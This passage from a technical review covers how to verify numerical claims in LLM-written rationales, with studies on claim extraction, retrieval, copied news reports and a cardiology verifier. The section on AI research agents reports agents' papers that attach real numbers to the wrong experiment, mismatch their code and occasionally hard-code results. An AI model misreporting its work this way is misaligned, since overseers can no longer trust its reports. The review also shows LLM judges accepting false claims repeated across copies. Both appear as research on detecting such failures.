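Manual audits usually find that claim extraction is accurate. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports an audit of 500 claims from memos about 30 companies. The extractor preserved the meaning of every claim, separated 96% of them correctly from the surrounding text, and gave 91% the right type. The paper is unfinished and has placeholders for some of its verifier results. In the audit for *TASCopilot*, a reviewer accepted 56 of 60 extracted records along with their quotations (93%, although the paper prints 95%).

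These audits are encouraging for text with many figures, since they included memos and physics papers. But they checked only claims that the extractor had produced, so they could not find any that it had missed. They also covered documents that mostly report facts, whereas rationales contain suppositions, unstated cut-offs and intermediate results. Even if each claim has a 99% chance of being faithful, a rationale with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming errors occur independently. None of these studies gives a separate error rate for thresholds or doses.

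### How the number of claims changes the score

Most factuality scores are based on precision, P = S/T, where T is the number of claims and S is the number that the evidence supports. The example rationale produced four claims, and only the third is wrong, so its precision is 3/4.

Another extractor might divide the same text more finely and add four true claims: that the patient has a pacemaker, that the pacemaker recorded an atrial rate, that the ESC defines high-rate episodes, and that the definition involves a rate. Precision would rise to 7/8, or 0.875, although the rationale hasn't changed and its cut-off is still wrong.

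Some scores also reward an answer for containing enough facts. Amatya and colleagues give the usual formula for recall, R = min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the target number. The final score, F1@K, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision. With K = 8, the first extraction has R = 3/8 and scores 0.5, and the second has R = 7/8 and scores 0.875.

Metropolitansky and Larson left atomicity out of their measures partly because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can become two claims, and one of those can yield the claim that California exists. Huang addresses this with a measure that gives a higher score when claims are distinct. A program groups claims when one implies another and calculates −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of claims in each group. If every claim repeats the same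 point, the result is 0. Some of the extra claims in the pacemaker example follow from the original four, so they would share groups with them and add little.

Extractors differ greatly in practice. Magomere and colleagues ran two prompts with the same small model on the same test texts. The FActScore prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and the VeriScore prompt 8.3. Verdicts based on FActScore's finer claims had a lower average F1 (65.5%) than those based on VeriScore's (69.8%).

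The unit matters even more when one program counts claims and another counts sentences. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash both ways. The model got 72.3% of claims right but only 46.2% of sentences, because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence count as wrong. If errors were independent, sentences with about 2.4 claims each would produce this gap, since 0.723^2.4 ≈ 0.46. The comparison is not exact, because they removed subjective claims but kept the sentences that contained them.

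The choice of claims to count also affects the score. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims irrelevant to the question, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the models that wrote long answers. The irrelevant claims were true more often than the relevant ones, so a model could raise its score by adding familiar facts.

An average is a poor way to report a single wrong cut-off. Oukelmoun and colleagues flag the whole response if the evidence contradicts even one claim more strongly than it supports it. Under this rule, the example rationale fails whether the extractor writes four claims or eight. But each extra claim increases the risk of a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct claims and its errors are independent, it will flag a fully correct rationale 7.8% of the time with four claims and 14.9% of the time with eight. A doctor can deal with a false alarm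 quickly if the program shows the flagged claim beside the sentence it came from.

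## Finding the authoritative value and comparing the figure with it

Extraction turns the pacemaker rationale into claims such as "the ESC defines atrial high-rate episodes by an atrial rate of at least 175 beats per minute". To check this claim, a verifier needs the authoritative document and a rule for comparing its figure with the claimed one.

### Sources that set a value and sources that record one

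Some values are set by a body with the authority to do so. A guideline panel sets a diagnostic cut-off, a regulator approves the dose on a drug label, and a parliament writes a deadline into a statute. The document that sets such a value is correct about it by definition. Even if the cut-off of 170 turns out to be a poor choice for patients, it remains the ESC's cut-off until the ESC changes it.

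Other values come from measurement, and their authoritative source is the record that first reported them, such as a trial's publication, a company's filing, a dataset or an experiment's log. A figure can match this record and still be wrong, because the measurement itself may be bad. For example, a pacemaker may count electrical noise as heartbeats and log a rate that the atria never reached.

Textbooks, reviews and news reports mostly repeat values from elsewhere. They help a checker find the original source but are risky substitutes for it. For example, a checker that relied on the review by Griffith Brookles and colleagues would approve the older cut-off of 175.

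*AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) ranks the claims in technical papers by the evidence behind them: experimental data first, then simulations, theoretical estimates, citations of other work and bare assertions by the author. This order suits measured values but not values that a document sets. A guideline's cut-off, for example, would count as a bare assertion, even though the guideline sets the cut-off by stating it.

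Du and colleagues' system also follows each citation to the cited work and checks whether the work supports the claim. If a rationale wrongly cited the ESC guideline for a cut-off of 190, this step should expose the error. They demonstrated the system on a single disputed paper about quantum computing, so its error rate is unknown.

### Editions, jurisdictions and conflicting authorities

The right edition of a guideline depends on the date the question is about. A doctor deciding on treatment today needs the guideline now in force, while a hospital reviewing a decision from 2022 needs the edition that applied then, which had the older cut-off of 175. A verifier can choose the right edition only if its collection records when each document took effect and when another replaced it.

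Large collections often lack publication dates. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, checked medical claims against 30.3 million passages from PubMed (an index of biomedical papers), the clinical reference StatPearls and medical textbooks. These passages had no dates. If a search returned one passage that gave a figure as 175 and another that gave it as 170, the verifier would have to guess which was newer.

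Two current documents can also disagree because they apply in different places. American cardiology societies define high blood pressure as at least 130/80 mmHg, while the European Society of Cardiology sets the threshold at 140/90. A patient with 135/85 has high blood pressure under the American definition only. Each body is the authority on its own definition, so if a rationale gives 140/90 without naming a body, a checker can't mark it right or wrong until someone decides which guideline applies to the patient.

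Some apparent conflicts disappear once the checker looks at what each source measured. The quantum-computing paper in *AutoVerifier* claimed that a quantum computer had solved certain problems faster than ordinary software. Its reported quantum runtimes, 0.2 to 2.2 seconds, left out about 2 seconds needed to prepare the program for the machine. The runtimes for the ordinary software left out a different kind of preparation, so the two sets of runtimes measured different things.

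If two bodies with authority over the same patient really do give different values, the checker should show both to the reader.

### Curated collections and open web search

A developer can give the verifier a fixed collection of vetted documents or let it search the web. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed collection to check answers to patients' questions. It splits an answer into claims and retrieves the five most relevant passages for each one from PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks. A language model then judges the claim true or false from those passages. The team removed Wikipedia from the collection because searches occasionally returned plots of medical television dramas.

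One study checked the same 300 answers against several sources. A language model had written the answers by expanding doctors' replies on an internet forum. The study judged 93% of the claims true against the doctors' own replies but only 63% against a curated collection. When models judged the claims from memory, GPT-4o accepted 70% and a medically trained model accepted 95%. Some of the claims that failed against the collection were true, and these failed mainly because the search had found no relevant passage.

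The curated check also needed 300 gigabytes of memory and four high-end graphics processors, while the check against GPT-4o's memory cost $10.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches at an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from web search. Five students of European affairs then reviewed most of the answers, for about €10 each.

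The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of reviews and the curated ones in 48.5%, largely because the curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013. Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the curated ones. These two rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but a curated article only as outdated. In 15 of their 77 written comments on web sources, reviewers complained that the answer cited a secondary report when a primary source was available, which is the mistake that matters most for a cut-off or a dose.

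Asking the model to prefer a list of trusted sites had little effect, raising the share of its citations that went to those sites from 12% to 21%. A developer who wants only official documents should therefore enforce the restriction in the search software. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of public bodies restricting sources on political questions, but that concern hardly applies to drug labels.

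The Icelandic study concerned answering questions, whereas the 2026 medical study by Huang and colleagues tested the two kinds of source for verification. Clinicians had marked errors in model answers about mental health and pregnancy, and GPT-5.4 tried to find them using retrieved passages. It refuted 22 of the 86 erroneous statements (25.6%) with the curated collection, 15 (17.4%) with Google and 13 (15.1%) with Google Scholar. Combining the two web sources also gave 15.1%. The curated collection therefore helped the model refute only seven to nine more errors than the web sources did, and the model failed to refute most of the errors with either kind of source.

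For figures with a known issuing body, a much smaller collection may work better. A cardiology department could keep the guidelines and drug labels it follows, with their dates, and search those first. If the value isn't there, web search can help find the primary document, and the verifier should read that document instead of the page that mentioned it.

### When several reports have one origin

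Web search can return the same statement many times with no new evidence behind it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026) looked for copying in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-identical one from another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 82% were real copies or had a common source, usually a news agency or a shared owner.

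In an experiment published in November 2026, the researchers then tested whether LLM judges treat copies of a report as confirmation. They used 80 false claims about invented people, so that no judge could know the answer, and attributed the reports of these claims to invented outlets. In some versions, they told the judge in a note that all the reports were reprints of one agency story. In another, they included a table that listed the same original source for every report, without comment. The table below shows the share of false claims each judge accepted.

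| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies with note | 3 copies with source table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 0% | 1% |

Three copies of a report persuaded the two small models much more often than one copy did. Ten copies persuaded them less often than three, and the experiment doesn't show why. Gemini Flash already believed most single reports, which left little room for an increase. Gemini Pro believed three reports more often than one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

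Gemini Pro used the information about common origin most consistently. Flash responded to it partly, and more strongly with ten copies, when the note cut its acceptance from 100% to 20%. Llama responded to the table but not to the note, and neither significantly affected phi4.

Even Gemini Pro didn't simply count the copies as one source. It should then have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did after a single report, but it accepted none. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning. A checker that passes such notes to its judge could therefore reject correct figures.

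Removing the copies before the judge saw them worked better. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed the judge only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied falsehoods it accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge, while the share of truths it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

But the software first has to recognise the copies. Text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints and none of the articles that language models had reworded. A second test, which compared the names and figures in two articles, caught 91% of one model's rewrites but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a common source, because journalists usually add their own details.

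Medical papers resemble that last group, since they take cut-offs from one another but word the surrounding text differently. Ten papers that give 175 may all have taken it from the older ESC guideline, and comparing their wording would not reveal this. Tracing their citations is more promising. If a guideline sets the value, the current guideline takes precedence however many papers give a different one.

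The experiment is limited evidence about figures because its claims concerned people, not thresholds, and its four judges are now old or small models. Repetition may also have less effect on a verifier with some knowledge of the subject. In the same experiment, judges accepted far fewer false claims when those claims contradicted facts they had learned.

### Comparing the figure with the source

Before comparing numbers, the verifier should establish that the claim and the source concern the same quantity, population and condition. Retrieved passages often fail this test. Huang and colleagues had a language model grade passages from four search methods on five criteria, including whether they covered the right patients and stated something definite about the claim. Only 14.5% of the best method's passages were satisfactory on all five.

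When a source and a claim cover different groups, it matters which group is broader. A rule for all adults covers adult women unless the document makes an exception, but a finding in men aged 18 to 65 does not establish a rule for all adults. A verifier may also have to combine passages, for example supporting a lower dose for elderly patients with one passage that links age to weaker liver function and another that links weaker liver function to a lower dose.

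Some unit conversions need facts about the patient as well as arithmetic. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the claim is that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the retrieved passage gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two agree for someone who weighs between 40 and 80 kg (400/10 and 400/5). For a patient of 90 kg, 400 mg is 4.4 mg per kilogram, which is below the range. The verifier should first check whether the passage is about adults, and then report the weight it assumed.

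Conversion can also reverse an inequality. A rate of *at least* 170 beats per minute means an average interval between beats of *at most* about 353 milliseconds. A program that converted the number but kept "at least" would accept rates below 170 and reject rates above it.

**Rounding and tolerance.** A measured value may reasonably appear in rounded form. A sensible rule accepts a claim *v* with *d* decimal places if the source value *u* satisfies

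|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.

A claim of 0.87 therefore matches any source value from 0.865 to 0.875. The permitted difference is smaller when the claim gives more digits.

A fixed percentage tolerance is a poor alternative. A tolerance of 5%, for example, would accept the wrong cut-off of 175. Values that a document sets should have no tolerance beyond the rounding from unit conversion.

**Ranges and inequalities.** A claim about the limits of a range is correct only if both limits match the source. If the source gives 5 to 10 mg per kilogram, "the range is 5 to 8" is wrong, even though the source permits every dose from 5 to 8. A claim that a dose falls within the range is correct if the dose lies between the source's limits.

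To compare inequalities, the verifier also has to know whether the data are whole numbers. When heart rates are recorded in whole beats per minute, "above 169" and "at least 170" select the same patients, but an average of 169.5 reported by a device meets only the first condition.

The following constructed examples apply these rules to the cases used so far.

| Claim in a rationale | Source | Verdict |
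|---|---|---|
| The ESC's cut-off is 175 | ESC 2024: at least 170 | Refuted, since a set value has no tolerance |
| A rate of 190 meets the ESC's rate criterion | ESC 2024: at least 170 | Supported, although 190 is not in the source |
| The ESC's criterion is a rate above 170 | ESC 2024: at least 170 | Refuted, because it excludes a rate of 170 |
| The ESC's criterion is an interval of at most 353 ms | ESC 2024: at least 170 | Supported after conversion and rounding |
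| ASSERT followed about 2,600 patients | ASSERT: 2,580 | Supported after rounding |
| ASSERT counted episodes above 190 | ESC 2024: at least 170 | Unverifiable, because the source is about something else |

Ordinary code can do this arithmetic more reliably than a language model. The model fills in the fields of the claim and of the passage so that the code compares the right pair of numbers.

### Why "not found" is different from "refuted"

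A source refutes a figure if it covers the same quantity, population, condition and edition but gives an incompatible value. If the verifier finds no source that covers all four, the figure may be invented, but the search may also have missed the right passage, or the collection may not contain it. The verifier should then return "unverifiable" and record where it looked. It should also return "unverifiable" if its sources conflict and it can't tell which one applies, but give the conflict as the reason.

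The number of unverifiable claims depends heavily on the search method. Huang and colleagues ran the same claims through the same verifier with different search methods. With MedCPT, a search model trained on medical text, the verifier found no evidence for 26% of the claims. With the general-purpose Qwen3, it found none for 8%. Most of the "not found" verdicts with MedCPT were therefore due to the search method.

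Their study also shows that counting missing evidence as an error catches more errors but makes the flags less reliable. On a set of claims with roughly balanced labels, flagging only refuted claims caught 25.6% of the errors that clinicians had marked, and 56.4% of the flags were correct. Also flagging claims without evidence raised the share of errors caught to 41.9% but lowered the share of correct flags to 46.8%. On the full collection, where errors were much rarer, the published scores imply that the share of correct flags fell from about 6% to 3%, so a doctor would have to check about thirty flags to find one real error.

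MedScore had no third verdict, so a true claim without a supporting passage counted as false. The curated Icelandic system handled the problem better. When it failed to answer a question, it usually said that its articles didn't contain enough information.

Failing to find a value is stronger evidence against a claim if the verifier has searched the only place where the value could be. For example, a rationale that says a particular drug label sets a limit of 40 mg makes a claim about the label's content, so a search of the whole label can refute it. The search must include tables and footnotes, because limits often appear there.

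### Misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents

Experiment logs are an unusually good test of this kind of checking, because every genuine result should be in them. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (October 2026) used the logs of AI research agents, which are language-model systems that run experiments and write papers about them. The material came from a public benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. The benchmark's organisers had released all 135 submissions with the agents' code and result files.

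An LLM judge examined each submission four times, giving 540 judgements, and only 21 submissions passed its integrity test. The judge rarely found overt cheating, with criteria about hard-coded results failing in 1% of cases. Criteria about whether the paper matched the code failed in 52%, and those about tracing numbers to their source failed in 38%. But the result depended on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with another model and set-up, 12 passed, compared with 6 under the original judge.

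The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were either settings or extraction errors. They could trace 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only for a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source in the files. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run.

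Some cases clearly look like misattribution. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline run, and another reported a standard deviation as an error. Other cases look like coincidence, such as a claimed multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a line recording a step time of 1.57 seconds.

Chance matches are a serious problem for the 81% estimate. When the researchers changed the last digits of 1,351 numbers from the papers, 87% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore often match by chance and be labeled "wrong source". That label applied to 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, which is about what chance alone could produce. The altered values are close to reported ones, so numbers invented from scratch might match less often. Even so, the count does not separate misattribution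 from invention as clearly as the paper suggests.

A simple search for a matching number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims, because there were so many numbers to match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a deterministic checker, which uses no language model and also tests whether a matching number has the right context.

The program first collects every entry in the result files that rounds to the claimed value. It sets aside raw data dumps, because a summary result rarely comes from one. For each remaining entry, it compares the words around the claim, *C*, with the words that label the entry, *E*, and calculates

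*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

The numerator is the number of shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long, general descriptions that share words with many claims. If the claim has nine words around it, the entry has four words and they share three, the score is 3/(√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The program keeps the highest score.

The program then repeats the search with ten decoys, neighbouring values that the paper did not report. For a claim of 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of two in the last digit, leaving out the claim itself. The program certifies the claim only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's, because a match is weak evidence if a neighbouring value fits the context just as well.

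In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the program certified it. In another paper, an error of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11. The program did not certify that claim, and the human annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

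**Results for the checker and the LLM verifier.** For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 received the text around each claim, the three best-matching entries and the annotators' written guide. The next table covers the 129 real claims not used to tune any method, 94 of which humans had traced to the right result. Precision and recall here measure how well each method accepts traceable claims, not how well it flags errors.

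| Method | Accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Deterministic checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Both checker and Claude | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The sample contains more certified claims than a typical paper, which inflates the checker's recall. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate recall on the held-out submissions at 34% and precision at 95%. The checker certified 85 of the 211 real claims, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable.

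Claude found nearly every traceable number but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 used a real value from the wrong source. The decoy test made little difference to precision on the labelled claims, where most of the precision came from comparing the context. But for values that were wrong by construction, it cut the share that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

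**Agreement with human labels.** Two annotators labelled 48 claims independently and agreed on 94% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 between the annotators but only 0.55 between Claude and the human labels. The 0.89 somewhat overstates the annotators' agreement, because the first annotator had corrected four labels after a check against the written rules. Kappa was 0.75 before those corrections. Both annotators were on the research team.

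By the researchers' adjusted estimates, 57% of the claims that the checker didn't certify in the held-out sample were traceable, as were 72% of those in the development sample. Treating every uncertified claim as false would therefore have rejected more good figures than bad ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the deterministic checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. When Claude accepted a claim the checker had left open, it was right 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to set priorities but not to give a final verdict. Their table also supports a stricter first step, because requiring Claude to agree with each certificate removed five of the checker's six wrong certificates and none of its 51 correct ones.

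The program needs result files with descriptive labels, whereas guidelines are mostly prose and tables, but the decoy test could still work for rationales. A developer could ask a verifier whether a guideline passage supports a cut-off of 170, then repeat the question with 165, 175 and 180. If the verifier also accepts those values, it is probably responding to the topic of the passage rather than to the specific number, and a person should check the number in the passage.

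## Measuring how often the verifier is right

Verifiers sometimes accept a wrong figure, such as the cut-off of 175, even when they can search the right guideline, and they also reject correct figures. To measure how often a verifier makes each mistake, someone has to judge the same claims without relying on it.

### Why flags cannot serve as the answer key

Suppose a developer runs a verifier on 1,000 claims, gets 72 flags and reports that the model made 72 errors. The developer is assuming that every flag is right and every accepted claim is correct. Under those assumptions, any verifier would get a perfect score, even one that flagged claims at random.

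Medical researchers call a milder form of this mistake incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates it with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict surgery on a broken finger. If the surgeons use that X-ray to decide whether to operate, the study will overestimate how well it predicts surgery.

Checking the verifier against another program's labels doesn't solve the problem. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, labelled 900 answers from three language models by hand and compared the labels with those of text-similarity measures, an entailment model and seven LLM judges. Two people who independently labelled 300 of the answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. The programs agreed with the human labels much less, and many of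 them erred mainly in one direction. A common cause of error was comparing an answer with a short reference answer and rejecting true details that the reference left out.

Human labels contain mistakes too. *DeepFact* (2026) re-examined 36 cases in which its verifier disagreed with a public benchmark, and attributed 32 of them to doubtful labels in the benchmark. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found 117 wrong labels and 68 verifier mistakes among the cases its annotators could settle. Such reviews are useful, but one that covers only disagreements favours the verifier, because nobody rechecks the labels it agreed with.

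### Precision, recall and the effect of base rates

In a hypothetical example, 30 of 1,000 claims are wrong. The verifier catches 80% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Correct claims | about 48 | about 922 | 970 |
| Total | about 72 | about 928 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong, is 24/72, or 33%. Recall, the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags, is 24/30, or 80%. The miss rate, the share of accepted claims that are wrong, is 6/928, or 0.6%. Some writers use "miss rate" for the share of wrong claims that the verifier accepts, which is 6/30, or 20%, here.

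Precision is low because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones. If π is the base rate (the share of all claims that are wrong), *r* the recall and *f* the share of correct claims that the verifier flags, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

If 300 of the 1,000 claims were wrong instead of 30, the same verifier would correctly flag 240 claims and wrongly flag 35, so its precision would be 87%. With 30 wrong claims, raising recall from 80% to 100% would lift precision only from 33% to 38%, while halving the rate of false flags would lift it to about 50%.

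Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) show in *HALLMARK* how much this matters for invented citations. In their main test set, 54% of the references were faulty, whereas they estimate that about 2% of references in conference submissions would be. The models in the table judged each reference from memory.

| Model | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged | Precision in the test set | Precision if 2% are faulty |
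|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 87% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 3% |

More than half of DeepSeek's flags are right in the test set, but if only 2% of references were faulty, someone would have to check nearly forty of its flags to find one faulty reference. Database searches did not make Sonnet's flags more likely to be right. With them, it caught more faulty references but flagged about 3.4 times as many sound ones as before, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match for it.

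Precision can be low even when a verifier ranks claims well. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared a verifier with human labels on 6,921 claims, of which 1,206 overlapped a passage that annotators had marked as unsupported. The verifier had an AUROC of 0.881 and, at the chosen threshold, caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims. But only 1,035 of the 2,584 claims it flagged were unsupported, a precision of 40%.

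### How the cardiology study worked

Masimov and colleagues, whose clinician found the cut-off of 175 in two answers, ran the most detailed test of a verifier on guideline figures. Their November 2026 study used 160 questions about four ESC guidelines. Of these, 100 described patients from 89 published and anonymised cases, and 60 asked about particular facts. Half of all the questions concerned the 2025 guideline on heart valves, which is the newest of the four and has the most thresholds.

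A language model drafted the questions and a practising internist approved them, correcting 40. The researchers also turned the guidelines into 627 structured records. They entered tables and figures by hand and checked them against the original documents, so that a copying error would not make a correct claim appear to contradict the guideline.

Each question went through five stages:

1. GPT-5.4 answered in six or seven sentences, without seeing the guidelines.
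2. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answer into atomic claims.
3. A search program retrieved the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini labelled each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable from those passages alone.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims. The program then split and checked the new answer, and repeated the correction up to three times if any claim was still refuted.

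The researchers tried four ways of retrieving passages. One searched whole records, each of which might contain an entire table of recommendations. The other three searched passages containing one recommendation each, drawn from all four guidelines, only the relevant guideline, or only its relevant section. All four set-ups checked the same initial answer, so differences between them at the first check came from retrieval or from the verifier's variability.

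The researchers ran everything three times, which gave 1,920 combinations of question, set-up and run. At the first check, the verifier flagged claims as refuted 606 times. Only 160 of these claims were distinct, because the same claim could come up in several set-ups and runs.

### Fewer than half of the flags were right

The audit classed 284 of the 606 flagged instances as real errors, in which the claim contradicted the guideline. In another 235, the verifier had wrongly refuted a claim that agreed with the guideline. In 50, the claim was correct according to another source and the guideline records did not directly contradict it. In the remaining 37, the claim followed a different edition of the guideline.

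| Passages searched | Flagged instances | Real errors | Precision | Distinct errors found in one run (average) | Found in three runs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71.2% |
| Smaller pieces, all guidelines | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71.2% |
| Smaller pieces, relevant guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 37.9% | 72.9% |
| Smaller pieces, relevant section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 41.2% | 79.7% |

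An evaluation that had trusted the flags would therefore have reported about twice as many errors as the verifier had really found.

Searching only the relevant section gave the best results on every measure, but with about 150 flags per set-up, a difference of six percentage points in precision could easily be due to chance. The section filter also relied on the researchers' record of which part of the guideline each question came from. A doctor may know which guideline applies but will seldom know the exact section, so another program would have to guess it.

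The precision figures depend on what counts as an error. When the verifier flagged a claim based on another edition, the audit counted the flag as a mistake, even though a doctor who wants the current cut-off would want a warning about an old one. Counting those 37 instances as real errors raises overall precision from 47% to 53%. The study isn't fully consistent, because its later review of accepted claims counted 175, the ESC's earlier figure, as an error.

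Precision also depends on whether one counts instances or distinct claims. An expert who looked up each of the 160 distinct flagged claims once would find 59 real errors (37%). This share is lower than for instances because the verifier tended to flag the same real error more times than the same correct claim.

Agreement between set-ups helped identify real errors. Claims that all four set-ups had flagged at least once were real errors 56.4% of the time, compared with 26.0% for claims that only one had flagged. Keeping only claims flagged by at least three set-ups would retain 38 of the 59 errors, with a precision of 50.7%.

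Of the 59 errors that the verifier flagged at least once, 42.4% were wrong thresholds, doses or limits, and 10.2% were false citations of a guideline. If the verifier misses small changes in a number more often than it misses false citations, wrong numbers make up more than 42.4% of all errors.

### What one run missed, and what nobody could count

A single run found only 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 errors, depending on the set-up, but three runs together found 71% to 80%. More than half of the errors that a set-up found appeared in just one of its runs. Masimov and colleagues attribute this to the models' randomness and recommend running the check three times. For one set-up, each run costs less than two US cents per question.

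The low single-run figures may partly reflect changes in the answers rather than errors the verifier missed. The paper describes one initial answer for each question *and run*, which implies that GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer each time. If it gave a wrong threshold in one run and the right one in the next, the calculation counts the second run as a miss even though there was no error to find. Measuring the verifier's own consistency would require running it several times on the same answer.

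Repeating the check on a fixed answer would probably still find more errors, but it would also add false flags. The study reports no precision for the three runs combined, so a developer can't tell from it how much extra reviewing the higher recall would require.

A larger limitation of both sets of recall figures is that the audit covered only flagged claims. The 59 errors therefore exclude any that the verifier accepted in every run and every set-up. The four set-ups together necessarily caught all 59, since an error had to be flagged in at least one of them to be counted.

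In medicine this is called partial verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, an angiogram. If doctors give the reference test only to patients with abnormal scans, they never discover the clots the scan missed, and the scan's recall looks too high.

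### A second verifier and a blind review

To find errors among the accepted claims, the researchers first had GPT-5.4 re-judge all 606 flagged instances and 300 claims that the verifier had labelled supported. GPT-5.4 received the same passages and instructions as the verifier. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the 906 verdicts (kappa 0.505, usually described as moderate agreement).

The second model refuted 234 of the 284 real errors, but it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit classed as verifier mistakes. Flagging only claims that both models refuted would raise precision from 47% to 61%, because 234 of the 383 remaining flags would be right, but it would miss 50 real errors that the first verifier caught.

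The audit may also have misclassified some of those 113 claims. The internist checked all 62 claims that the audit had provisionally classed as real errors, and moved three to another class. The paper doesn't describe a similar check of the claims classed as verifier mistakes, so the internist's review could lower the count of real errors but not raise it. In the extreme case that all 113 were real errors, precision would be 66%, so the estimate depends heavily on labels that no clinician confirmed.

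The internist then judged 100 of the accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict. The sample consisted of all 11 claims the second model had refuted and 89 chosen at random from the other 289.

| Accepted claims | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accepted | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Second model refuted | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |

Five wrong claims out of 100 would suggest a miss rate of 5%, but the sample deliberately contained too many disputed claims. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

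(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) ≈ 3.2%,

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. All five errors were small deviations from the guideline, such as the two cut-offs of 175, and none was a wholesale invention.

A disputed claim was about twelve times as likely to be wrong as one that both models accepted, so disputed claims are worth an expert's time. But checking only those would miss most of the errors. Although the second model had refuted three of the five wrong claims in the sample, disputed claims account for only about a third of the errors among all accepted claims after weighting. Both estimates rest on very few cases.

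Estimating recall from the miss rate avoids the bias of looking only at flags. Masimov and colleagues estimate that 452 of the 14,274 claims the verifier accepted were wrong. Adding the 284 real errors it flagged gives 736, so recall was about 284/736, or 39%. Given the uncertainty in the miss rate alone, recall could be anywhere between 23% and 75%. On this estimate, about 4.9% of all claims were wrong. The verifier flagged only 2.3% of the correct claims, but there were so many of them that more than half of its flags were false.

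One internist, who is also a co-author, approved the questions, confirmed the errors and carried out the blind review. Nobody measured whether a second clinician would have agreed. The blind review covered only a sample of claims labelled "supported", so it did not measure errors among claims labelled "unverifiable", which include all the patient-specific claims.

### When correction makes an answer worse

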